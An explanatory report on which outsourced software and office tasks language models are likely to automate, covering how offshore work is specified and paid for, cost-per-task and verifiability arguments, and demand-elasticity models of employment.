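# Which office and outsourced software tasks language models are most likely to automate, and why

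## How outsourced software work is divided, specified and paid for

Outsourcing means buying work from another firm, while offshoring means moving work to another country, either to another firm or to the company's own branch there. Companies in North America and Europe have done both at once for about four decades, especially in India, where labour can cost 60 to 80% less than in the West, according to the news site Rest of World. India's technology services employed 7.5 to 8 million people in 2023, and customer service another 2 to 2.5 million, according to the *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Besides software, companies outsource office work such as call handling, payroll and document processing, which is known as business process outsourcing (BPO). Some clients also run their own offshore offices, known as captive centres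 or, in India, global capability centres.

Some outsourced software work fits the common picture of offshore programmers doing small, closely specified tasks in teams whose members change often, but other work fits it badly. Work that does fit looks easy to hand to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding tools, because the instructions already exist in writing.

### From a request to an accepted change

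In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank's billing department wants to give a rebate on payment fees to corporate customers above a certain volume. Someone in the department explains this to the bank's IT staff in a few sentences. An analyst then writes a specification, a document that describes what the software must do completely enough for someone outside the project to build it. The analyst has to settle whatever the few sentences left open, such as whether "volume" means the number of payments or their value, and what happens to a customer who joins in the middle of a month.

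A project manager then splits the specification into tickets, which are recorded units of work such as a fault to fix or a small feature to add. One ticket might cover the calculation of the rebate and another the new line on the invoice. A developer in India picks up the first ticket, reads the code around the calculation, changes the code and tries it out. A tester, often on the same offshore team, checks the new version against the specification. The bank's staff then run the acceptance test, which decides whether delivered work meets its specification. If the change passes, the bank puts it into service; otherwise the ticket goes back to the developer with a note.

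The firm that sells the work, called the vendor, often keeps a few people at the client's office to relay questions between the two firms. *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) examines six projects at a large German bank. Once the projects were under way, the Indian vendors had 8 people at the bank and 56 in India, according to the paper's staffing figures.

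Clients and vendors divide the steps differently from project to project. For a web portal, one bank had a German vendor analyse the requirements and an Indian vendor do the design, coding and testing. For a new billing system, the Indian vendor was to write the functional specifications too, but the bank's staff found so many gaps in them that the bank took back every task except the programming. *The Amount of Control in Offshore Software Development Projects* defines offshore software development as design, coding, testing and implementation by a foreign vendor, and does not mention deciding what the software should do.

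### The kinds of work clients send out

Much outsourced software work is application maintenance, which keeps existing business software running through fixes, small changes and updates. Vendors also provide technical support, which they divide into levels, including L1 for scripted help and L2 for standard fault-finding. The sizes below are rough orders of magnitude, and the last column is a judgement about the typical case.

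| Kind of work | Usual size of one unit | How complete the written instructions are |
|---|---|---|
| L1 support | Minutes | Nearly complete: agents follow a script |
| Manual testing | Minutes to hours per test case | High, once someone has written down the steps and expected results |
| L2 support | Hours | Partial: procedures exist, but the user's report may mislead |
| Maintenance: fault fixes | Hours to days | Partial: the ticket gives the symptom, not the cause |
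| Maintenance: version upgrades | Days | High |
| Small features | Days to weeks | Medium to high, depending on the analyst |
| Data migration | Weeks to months | High for which old field goes where, low for oddities in old records |
| Whole-system projects | Months to years | Low at the outset |

Outsourced work can be divided into tasks as small as a single query, which one client's offshore agents took 18.2 minutes on average to resolve, according to a software supplier interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI* (2017). A manager at Genpact, a large business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, described a similar kind of office task called "swivel-chair work", in which employees move data between systems that are not connected. Reconciliation was a step up, because staff compare invoices and bills that do not agree and must use some judgement to work out why.

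A custom dashboard is a medium-sized project, which NITI Aayog estimates once took a mid-sized vendor's team of developers and testers six to eight weeks. Larger projects are outsourced too. By 2009, companies were already offshoring complex, customised strategic systems as well as routine, transaction-based ones (Rai et al., 2009).

Companies spend less than half of their technology budgets on new code. NITI Aayog puts application development at almost a quarter of an organisation's technology spending. An Infosys executive told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that enterprises spent 65 to 70% of their IT budgets on infrastructure and routine support. These are shares of clients' whole budgets, not of what they outsource, but they suggest that much of the available work is maintaining existing systems.

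### Why the work comes in small written pieces

Distance is the most obvious reason outsourced work is divided into small, closely specified tickets. A programmer who sits beside the billing department can ask what "volume" means, but one in Bengaluru needs the answer on the ticket. Dibbern and colleagues describe two ways to close this knowledge gap. The client can teach the vendor's staff about its business, which is slow, or write instructions so detailed that the programmer need not understand the business at all. They call the second approach, which produces these tickets, knowledge substitution.

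Time differences should have the same effect, since an unanswered question can delay work by a day. In the German projects, the researchers found no evidence that the time difference caused problems or extra costs, but India is only three and a half to four and a half hours ahead of Germany. A client in New York shares far less of the working day with an Indian vendor, so the finding may not apply there.

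Fixed-price contracts also give both sides a reason to want a deliverable that someone can test, because the vendor needs to know when it has finished and the client needs grounds for refusing poor work. Infosys, India's second-largest software exporter, warns investors in its annual filing with the American securities regulator (*Form 20-F*, 2025) that its client contracts are often conditional on its performance.

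When a developer leaves, the firm loses whatever that person knew and had not written down. Attrition is the share of a firm's staff who leave in a year. *Indian IT Services Industry* (2024), by the rating agency ICRA, shows average attrition at five large Indian firms (Tata Consultancy Services or TCS, Infosys, HCL Technologies, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) rising from about 18% in 2019 to a peak of about 23% in the first half of 2022, then settling near 13%. The table compares this average with the rates for the two largest firms. The company figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the newspaper Deccan Herald. Those for 2022 come from Vidya S's *Infosys Q4 results* (2022) and SightsIn Plus' *Over 2 Lakh employees left in last 1 year*. The latest come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition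 Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

| Quarter ending | TCS | Infosys | Average of five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | – | – | about 18% |
| September 2020 | 8.9% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2021 | 11.9% | 20% | – |
| March 2022 | 17.4% | 27.7% | about 23% |
| June 2022 | 19.7% | 28.4% | about 23% |
| December 2023 | – | – | about 13% |
| September 2025 | – | 14.3% | – |
| September 2026 | 13.3% | 12.7% | – |

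Staff turnover in the industry varies from year to year. In 2020 it was below 10% at both TCS and Infosys. A year later it was under 12% at TCS but had reached 20% at Infosys. ICRA attributes the 2022 peak to heavy hiring and a shortage of workers after the pandemic. At today's rates, a team of eight loses about one member a year.

Company attrition understates how often the people on a project change, because it leaves out those whom the vendor moves elsewhere. In one of the German projects, experienced staff built up a local team and then left it to less experienced colleagues. In another, the onsite coordinator changed almost every year. Staffing was more stable on the bank's largest redevelopment, where the vendor's manager put attrition at 7 to 8%, against an Indian average of about 30% at the time, and a bank employee reported dealing with the same people throughout.

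### What the client pays beyond the invoice

Clients do much of the work of writing everything down. Dibbern and colleagues examined this work in the German study to find out why some offshore projects save money and others do not, despite the large wage gap. Earlier research they cite put realised savings at 20 to 50%, but also found that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more than before.

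They chose three development and three maintenance projects, all of similar size and all with outside Indian vendors, and made sure to include both successes and disappointments. They held 27 interviews, mostly with the bank's staff but also with the vendors'. Two of the researchers separately coded the transcripts and rated each project's extra costs, meaning all the time and money the client spent beyond its payments to the vendor. These costs fell under four heads:

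- specification and design, the work of defining what the vendor should build;
- knowledge transfer, or teaching the vendor's staff about the business and its systems;
- coordination of the people on both sides;
- control, which includes checking the vendor's work.

Costs rose with the amount of client-specific knowledge a project required. The worst case was the redevelopment of the bank's current-account system, which replaced two systems that had grown over almost 30 years. They contained business rules that the business department had forgotten, and the documentation was enormous but incomplete. The plan was for the vendor to do 60% of the work, but a bank manager estimated that it did 30%. On the billing system, the project manager complained that the requirements had to be so precise that "in the end, we have done most of the work". The project manager also needed three additional people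 at the bank, which cost about 600,000 euros.

A maintenance contract for two payment applications was at the other extreme, with low extra costs. The tasks were mostly standard, such as upgrading a database, and the bank could document most of the process. Two of the vendor's staff had also worked with the bank before, so good documentation was not the only reason extra costs were low.

Many of the difficulties arose from tacit knowledge, which is what people know about a system or a client but have never written down. On a payment platform that the bank handed over for maintenance, the project manager guessed that 60% of the knowledge was written down and the rest was in people's heads. Staff turnover made this worse, because the bank's employees had to explain the same things again to each newcomer. But turnover was not the main cause, since the redevelopment project had some of the highest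 extra costs and very little turnover.

The bank's interviewees also blamed culture. They said that the Indian teams followed the specification exactly, even where it had gaps, and seldom admitted to not understanding. One vendor's representative denied that culture was ever a problem. Many of the developers had come straight from university, which could also explain much of this behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their German background may have influenced their interpretation.

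Six projects at one bank cannot show how common such costs are, particularly since the researchers picked them for contrast. The bank also kept no record of its staff's hours, so the high, medium and low ratings rest on what people remembered. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to be useful. A specification costs little when the work is standard but a lot when the client's own systems are old and unusual.

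### The staffing pyramid and three ways of charging

Vendors keep their prices low partly through the staffing pyramid, a team with many junior workers under a few senior ones. Suppose a senior engineer costs the vendor $60 an hour, a mid-level engineer $30 and a junior $15. A team of one senior, two mid-level engineers and seven juniors costs an average of $22.50 an hour per person. If all seven juniors stay and become mid-level engineers, the average rises to $33, which reduces the vendor's price advantage.

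Vendors therefore need a steady supply of recruits at the bottom of the pyramid, and they need some people to leave. An interviewee at one vendor told Dibbern and colleagues, "We need attrition." MIT Technology Review reported that by 2017 firms had promoted so many of their cheap recruits that they could no longer afford thousands of mid-level engineers. Adjusting the pyramid remains one of the main ways vendors manage costs, according to ICRA's *Indian IT Services Industry* (2026).

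How a vendor charges determines who gains when work takes less time. Under an hourly contract, also called "time and material" or man-day billing, the client pays for the effort and bears the risk of an overrun. Such contracts also reward vendors for using large teams, since more people mean a bigger bill. Under a fixed price, the vendor bears the risk of an overrun and keeps whatever it saves. Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays for a measured result instead of hours worked, such as a fee for each invoice correctly processed.

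A vendor that bills $25 an hour earns $250 for a ticket that takes ten hours. If a new tool halves the time, the vendor earns only $125. With a fixed price of $250, it would still earn the full amount, at least until the client asked for a discount at the next renewal.

Five of the six German projects ran at a fixed price, but the bank's staff still did some of the vendor's work. Billing by effort has nevertheless persisted. In 2017, MIT Technology Review described a move towards paying for outcomes, but in 2026 an Indian executive told Rest of World that the industry's model was still based on man-day billing. At the same time, vendors were increasingly tying fees to results, according to a Reuters report on the site of the broker Zerodha. Revenue has also moved with headcount. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, ICRA's five firms needed about 2,000 employees for every $100 million of revenue, with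 little change from year to year.

### Terms for the effect of AI on work

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code base, edits it, runs tests and repeats until it stops or succeeds. Given the ticket for the bank's rebate, it could attempt the steps the developer now does, and perhaps the tester's too. This is automation if the agent does those steps in place of a person, and augmentation if the developer uses it to finish sooner or do the job better.

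Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do a task or shorten the time it takes. A highly exposed job may still be safe. Displacement is a fall in the demand for workers because their tasks have been automated. Whether automation causes displacement depends partly on how much more software clients order when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

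Researchers often use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the labour market. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. If orders for coding fell by 30% after the release of a new model while orders for some manual service fell by 10%, the method would attribute a drop of 20 percentage points to the model. That estimate is valid only if orders for both kinds of work would have changed by the same percentage without the model.

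## The case that small, specified tasks are automated first

Some investors and commentators expect language models to take over small, specified coding tasks before most other software and office work, and expect the people who do those tasks to lose their jobs. The commentator Zhaozhao explains why in *做空印度的不是AI，是数字时代的能力斩杀面* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Zhaozhao argues that AI is strongest at closed tasks, which have complete context, clear rules and checkable results, and that Indian outsourcing firms have sold such tasks by the hour for about 25 years. Their business grew out of fixing old programs before 2000, because software that stored years as two digits would misread the date. Western companies did not want to use expensive engineers for this repetitive work.

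Most of the arguments here support the claim that agents will manage small, specified tasks sooner than others, but not the separate claim that the people who now do those tasks will lose their jobs.

### From a ticket to an agent

A language model works from a prompt, the text a user gives it. The Indian developer on the bank's rebate project also works from text, since the ticket, the specification and the existing code are nearly everything the team in India receives. The bank has therefore already written most of what a coding agent would need. In-house programmers get many instructions aloud, which someone would have to write down before an agent could use them. The advantage depends on the quality of the specification. Gaps like those in the German bank's billing project would mislead an agent too, especially if it guessed when a person would have asked.

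The client also needs a way to catch bad work, because language models make mistakes. A client with an offshore vendor already has one, the acceptance test. In the model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a company can safely hand a task to a machine only if the machine costs less than the worker and a person can check the result at a price the company is willing to pay. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

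In their model, work is harder to check when its errors take longer to surface. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. The bank's rebate falls in between, because a wrong formula might go unnoticed until a customer reads the invoice.

Short tasks also leave less room for errors to build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its own mistakes would finish a 20-step task correctly 82% of the time, but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Real agents do better on long tasks because they run tests and correct some of their errors. Greater accuracy also helps, since an agent that got each step right 99.9% of the time would finish the 200-step task correctly 82% of the time. This is a reason to expect small tickets to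 be automated before whole systems, though whole systems could also be automated if agents become reliable enough.

High staff turnover can make a team's work easier to automate, because the work can't rely as much on tacit knowledge. A programmer with ten years at the bank may know why one customer has an odd discount that no document explains. Neither an agent nor a developer who joined the offshore team last month would know. When a team changes often, the vendor and the client have to write down what newcomers need, and the agent can read it too.

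This is the weakest step. It is an inference from how such teams work, and the German projects are partial evidence against it, because the bank's employees there kept explaining unwritten knowledge to newcomers, and an agent would need the same explanations. Attrition at the large vendors is also lower now than people commonly assume.

Finally, the client can change suppliers without changing much else. It already sends out tickets and tests what comes back, so it could assign some tickets to an agent and keep the same specifications and tests. It could then order fewer hours or let a contract lapse without dismissing any of its own staff. This could affect how quickly people lose their jobs once an agent can do the work, but not whether an agent can do it.

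### Routine tasks and offshorable jobs

The idea that machines take specified work first is older than language models. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, broke jobs into tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeeping calculations fit this definition, while solving new problems and persuading people do not. In their model, an economy's output Q depends on both kinds of work:

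Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

L_R is the routine work that people do, C is the work that computers do, L_N is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Because the model adds L_R and C together, a unit of computing can exactly replace a unit of routine labour, so when computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work must fall too. Nonroutine work becomes more valuable because each hour of it is combined with more routine work.

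American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Routine work's share of labour declined from the 1970s, and the decline was concentrated in industries that were computerising rapidly. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

A task is routine in the sense of Autor and colleagues only if someone can write down the procedure for doing it. Offshore programming tasks are not routine just because they come with specifications. The rebate ticket specifies the result but not which of several thousand files to open, or how to change the calculation without breaking another one. Nobody could write down a general procedure for turning specifications into working code, so the computers of 2003 could not do the rebate ticket, however complete it was.

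A job that companies send abroad is not necessarily routine either. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked 817 American occupations by how easily companies could move them to another country. His main test was whether workers could deliver the service electronically over long distances with little loss of quality. Computer programmers and data entry keyers shared the top score of 100, while lawyers scored 25 or below. Blinder saw that offshorable jobs and routine jobs overlap, because simple tasks are easier to send abroad. But he named programming, statistical analysis and manuscript editing as offshorable work that is complex and requires a lot of judgement.

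Blinder based his ranking largely on his own judgement. In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009), Blinder and Krueger used surveys instead, and found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. So the fact that work is offshored doesn't show that it is routine and therefore likely to be automated.

Blinder's test still applies to language models, but for a different reason. If a worker in Bengaluru can do a job entirely over the internet, all its inputs and outputs are data, and an agent can work through the same connection. A taxi driver's job fails the test, and a language model cannot do that job alone either. But many jobs in rich countries pass the test, including much programming that companies have never sent abroad.

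### Where language models break the older account

Autor and colleagues gave reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of a nonroutine task. People do it easily but cannot state the rules they follow. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell." At the time, the need for explicit instructions limited what computers could do. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues wrote that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

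Language models are neural networks that do many things nobody has reduced to rules. They learn to write code from examples, without anyone stating how a good programmer decides what to change. The lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) use Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. Machines are therefore no longer limited to tasks with explicit rules. This makes the rebate ticket a candidate for automation, but also much work that has no specification, so it doesn't explain why specified tasks would be automated first.

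In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job in the 1980s was to ask whether someone could specify it as a simple procedure. For AI, he writes, the best predictor is whether someone can verify the result. Catalini and colleagues similarly classify work by whether people can measure it instead of whether it is routine, and they expect machines to take over measurable work however complex or prestigious it is.

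Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, agrees with AI enthusiasts about which tasks will be automated first but expects far smaller benefits. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he argues that early studies exaggerate AI's likely benefits because they cover tasks that are easy to learn. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, these are tasks in which the action leads directly to the outcome and success is easy to measure. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

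On this account, the acceptance test matters more than the specification. The specification is still useful, because nobody can test a change without first deciding what it should do.

### Why checkable work is easier to train on

AI companies can train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Karpathy lists three conditions for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start the task again, it must be able to make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to reward them. A coding task with automated tests meets all three, because the company can restore the original code, let the model try again and run the tests without paying a person to read each answer.

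Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, breaks the idea down further. Wei, another AI researcher, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task depends on five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing.

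The rebate ticket has the first property if the specification is complete, and the next two if the bank has automated tests. The fourth is less certain, because code can pass every test and still charge the wrong fee to a customer who joins mid-month if no test covers that case. The fifth matters less because, as Wei notes, averaging passes and failures over many problems also gives a usable score.

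Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading code to find errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases lets people quickly check any number of solutions. Clients and vendors do some of this work when they write down test steps and expected results. But Wei notes that for some data-processing programs, which are close to back-office software, following someone else's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing it.

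This argument has two limits. First, AI companies train models on tasks that are scored automatically, whereas the bank's own staff run its acceptance test. The training helps a model with the bank's ticket only to the extent that the ticket resembles the training tasks. Second, a software company in California may have far better automated tests than a bank with a 30-year-old accounts system. Verifiability helps explain why models improve faster at coding than at business strategy, for example, but by itself it gives no reason to expect outsourced coding to be automated before in-house coding.

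### What an accepted task costs

A client deciding between an agent and an offshore developer can compare what each costs per successful result. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an agent succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt. Their formula leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded. For outsourced work that cost is too large to ignore, so it belongs in the formula:

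Cost per accepted task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

The prices and success rates in this table are illustrative.

| Who does the ticket | One attempt | One check | Success rate | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $5 | $60 | 50% | $130 |
| Agent | $5 | $60 | 90% | $72 |
| Offshore coder | $150 | $60 | 90% | $233 |

Each attempt by the agent costs $65, made up of $5 of computing and $60 of someone's time. If it succeeds 28% of the time, each success costs about $233, roughly the same as the coder, and at higher success rates the agent is cheaper. Most of the agent's cost is checking, so the case for automating small, specified tasks first depends heavily on cheap tests. Measured success rates vary widely with the kind of task.

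The formula assumes that an agent has the same chance of success each time it retries a ticket, which is often not true. An agent might solve half of all tickets at the first attempt and never solve the rest. In that case the client could let the agent try once and send the tickets it fails to the coder. This would cost an average of $182 per ticket, more than the $130 in the table but less than the $233 for the coder alone. The break-even success rate remains 28% if the coder does as well on the leftover tickets as on the others. If the leftover tickets are harder than average, the agent needs a somewhat higher success rate to be worth trying.

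The formula also makes a more important assumption, that the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses one failure in ten. About 9% of the changes accepted from an agent with a 50% success rate would then be faulty, compared with about 1% of the coder's. The coder would be cheaper if each hidden fault cost the bank more than about $1,400, which an error in a large corporate customer's fees could easily do. An agent with a 90% success rate would remain cheaper than the coder, because no more of its accepted changes would be faulty.

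### Does cheap labour protect the work?

The example partly supports the objection that companies have less reason to automate work that is already cheap. The next table gives the success rate at which an agent breaks even for different prices of labour and checking. It keeps the $5 run and the coder's 90% success rate, and all the prices are again illustrative. The $600 coder represents someone in a rich country. The $150 coder costs 75% less, which is within the range of savings that Rest of World reports for India.

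| Cost of one check | Coder at $75 | Coder at $150 | Coder at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| $60 | 43% | 28% | 9% |
| $600 | 81% | 73% | 45% |

If a ticket costs $60 to check, an agent has to succeed 28% of the time to undercut the offshore coder, but only 9% of the time to undercut the one in a rich country. Low wages therefore delay automation, and if everything else were equal, the expensive programmers would go first. The case for offshore work going first depends on that work being easier to check, which can outweigh the lower wage. If an in-house task done by a $600 coder also costs $600 to check, the agent has to succeed 45% of the time to break even, compared with 28% for the offshore ticket with a $60 check.

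The protection also weakens as agents improve. To compete with an agent that has a 50% success rate, the coder in the example would have to charge less than $57 a ticket, and at a 90% success rate, less than $5. Huxiu's *印度最赚钱的生意，被AI连根拔起？* (2026) makes the same point with annual pay: an Indian engineer costs $15,000 to $20,000, compared with $150,000 for an American one, but still needs a salary and an office. Cheap labour can even make the agent more competitive. If offshore testers reduced the cost of a check from $60 to $20, the agent would break even against the $150 coder at a 13% success rate instead of 28%.

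The columnist Andy Mukherjee compares Indian programmers with Indian cotton spinners in the 18th century, citing work by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours of labour, and Indian spinners were reputed to be the best in the world. By 1795, machines had cut the labour to 300 hours. Low wages cannot make up for a 99% reduction in labour. The comparison shows that skilled, low-paid workers can lose to machines, but it is not evidence that coding agents will save labour on anything like that scale.

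### The 2023 forecast and the people who hold the view now

In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, told analysts at the bank UBS that India's "outsourced coders up to level three programmers" would be gone within a year or two. He gave two reasons, according to Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years*. He said that models were like "really talented grads", and that AI would most affect people who work at a computer where "no one ever sees you". The second reason is close to Blinder's test for offshorability, so it applies to many kinds of remote work, whether or not the work comes in small, specified pieces.

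According to Business Insider's *A top AI expert says most outsourced coders in India* (2023), Mostaque also said that in France "you'll never fire a developer", and attributed the difference to stronger protection for French workers. That part of the forecast was based on how easily workers can be dismissed rather than how easily their tasks can be automated. Mostaque then softened the claim, saying that the AI would be a "co-pilot", so programming would need fewer people, and that it was an open question whether other work would need them.

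The deadline passed in July 2025, and the programmers were not gone. Nasscom, the Indian industry's association, put the industry's workforce at 5.67 million in a 2025 report, according to Huxiu. It expected technology companies to employ about six million people directly in the year to March 2026, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. These totals cover more than junior programmers, but they would almost certainly have fallen if most of the juniors had lost their jobs. The forecast was wrong about the date, but that counts less against the claim that small, specified tasks are automated first, because the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's.

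In February 2026 the investor Vinod Khosla made an even broader forecast, that IT services and business process outsourcing would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years" (Business Today, 2026). His reason, according to The American Bazaar, is that AI "replicates cognitive labor itself", unlike earlier technologies such as the smartphone. He expects deep disruption in law, medicine and accounting to take a decade or two, so he too expects outsourced work to be automated first. But his reason applies to all cognitive labour, so it does not explain that order. Khosla has also invested in OpenAI (Fortune, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be*, 2026) and would profit if he were right.

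Mukund Jha, who runs the app-building company Emergent, believes that two to three million Indian IT workers are at great risk. Huxiu quotes him arguing that foreign companies outsourced software because it was slow and expensive to make, and that now anyone can make it. If he is right, clients would build software themselves instead of replacing a human supplier with an agent. Jha sells a tool that lets people build their own software, so he also has a commercial interest in the claim.

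Policy Circle, an Indian policy site, argues that India's advantage was its ability to organise large numbers of graduates for "codified cognitive work", and that models can now reconcile accounts, answer routine queries and write elementary code. It says multinational clients can adopt the technology quickly because they already have cloud systems and usable data, and that they will ask for the same output from fewer billable employees. It still expects the industry to survive, predicting that exports may keep growing while vendors hire fewer graduates, which would reduce the share of junior staff.

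## The case that cheaper software creates more work

Even if agents take over most small, specified coding tasks, the people who now do them may keep their jobs. When software becomes cheaper, clients may order so much more of it that vendors need as many people as before, or more. The Boston University economist James Bessen gives perhaps the strongest version of this argument in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026). Programmers' productivity has risen for decades without reducing their number. In the United States, output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, thanks to tools such as automated testing and cloud computing. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, productivity growth rose from 3.9% to 6.0% a year, but output has grown faster, at about 9.3% a year. Bessen therefore doubts that a 50% productivity gain from AI would put developers out of work.

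In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are also cautiously optimistic about demand for software engineers. K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, and other Indian IT bosses believe the world will need more technology workers, many of them Indian, according to Al Majalla's *Will chatbots eat India's IT industry?* Nasscom, the Indian vendors' association, also forecast employment growth. The vendors and Nasscom have an obvious interest in this view.

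### From a price cut to a number of jobs

A tool that saves labour has two opposite effects on employment. Each piece of software takes less work, but its price falls and clients buy more pieces. If labour per piece falls by a share a, the price falls by a share p and the price elasticity of demand is e, then:

New employment ÷ old employment = (1 − a) × (1 − p)^(−e)

Suppose a tool cuts the labour needed for each change by 30%. If labour makes up about 92% of the vendor's price and its other costs stay the same, the price can fall by 27.5%. If the elasticity of demand is 1, clients then order 38% more changes, and a vendor that had 100 programmers needs 97. Employment falls unless the elasticity is at least about 1.11. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) models a market where competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. In that case the price falls by the full 30%,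 and the threshold is exactly 1.

The next table shows how many programmers the vendor needs after the same 30% saving, starting from 100.

| Price cut | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 | e = 2 | Break-even e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76 | 82 | 89 | 97 | 2.19 |
| 27.5% | 82 | 97 | 113 | 133 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 84 | 100 | 120 | 143 | 1.00 |

How vendors charge therefore affects jobs. If a vendor on a fixed-price contract keeps half the saving, its clients have much less reason to order more software.

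The client's own costs also raise the threshold. Suppose a bank spends $40 of its staff's time on specifications and checks for every $100 it pays the vendor. A 27.5% cut in the invoice lowers the bank's total cost by only 20%, so employment at the vendor holds only if the elasticity of demand with respect to total cost exceeds 1.63. The threshold would fall if AI also made specifications and checks cheaper.

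The more labour a tool saves, the more elastic demand must be to preserve jobs. With the same cost structure, a tool that saved 90% of the labour would cut the price by 82.5%, and the break-even elasticity would be 1.32. If a tool saved all the labour, no amount of extra demand would preserve the jobs. Bessen acknowledges this but thinks it is rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he says only one, elevator operator, disappeared largely because of automation. That record is only moderately reassuring, because it reflects machines that could do a narrower range of tasks than language models can.

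### How strongly demand responds

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for outsourced software or IT services. Bessen's figures for American output are not a substitute, because demand also grew for reasons other than price, such as the spread of smartphones.

The closest estimates are of how demand for language models, which are an input to software, responds to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run price elasticity just above 1 and conclude that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use, as happened with coal after the steam engine improved. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, although people used some very cheap models for far more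 tasks than before. Companies may take years to plan new software around lower prices, so short-run figures could understate the eventual response.

Exchange rates provide further evidence on whether lower prices bring more work, since a weaker rupee makes Indian services cheaper abroad. Earlier studies disagree about whether this affects India's services exports, according to the Reserve Bank of India. The bank's own analysis found that the real exchange rate, which adjusts for differences in inflation, was a key determinant of those exports, Business Standard reported. But a weaker rupee may only move orders to India from other countries. AI lowers costs for vendors everywhere, so it could create more work only if clients bought more software in total.

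Older industries show how much elasticity can change. By Bessen's rough estimates, it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth in the United States, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Employment in both industries grew for decades as productivity rose, but later shrank. Bessen explains this with an idea from the 19th-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, that people have many uses for a product and value each use differently. A price cut adds many new uses when most are still too expensive, but few when people have already met most of their needs.

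The same thing could happen with software. A client might have 100 possible projects worth $40,000 on average, with a few worth much more and many worth less. The client buys every project worth more than its price. If the values follow an exponential distribution, one of the shapes Bessen considers, the elasticity of demand at any price is that price divided by the average value. The table assumes that vendors pass on all savings.

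| Price of a project | Projects bought | Elasticity at that price | Programmers needed (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 14 | 2 | 100 |
| $40,000 | 37 | 1 | 136 |
| $20,000 | 61 | 0.5 | 112 |
| $10,000 | 78 | 0.25 | 72 |

The first halving of the price creates jobs, but later ones destroy them. Someone who saw only the first two rows would correctly conclude that cheaper software had always meant more programmers. Bessen expects large numbers of new software products to keep appearing for now, but nobody knows which row describes the industry today. Demand for cotton took more than a century to saturate, but demand for software could saturate much sooner if AI cuts the price of software much faster than machines cut the price of cloth.

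### More software, and software nobody could afford before

The simplest way cheaper software could create work is for clients to order more of what they already buy. The bank's billing department may have a dozen other changes it wants after the rebate, and at a lower price it could order them all this year.

So far, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new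 apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

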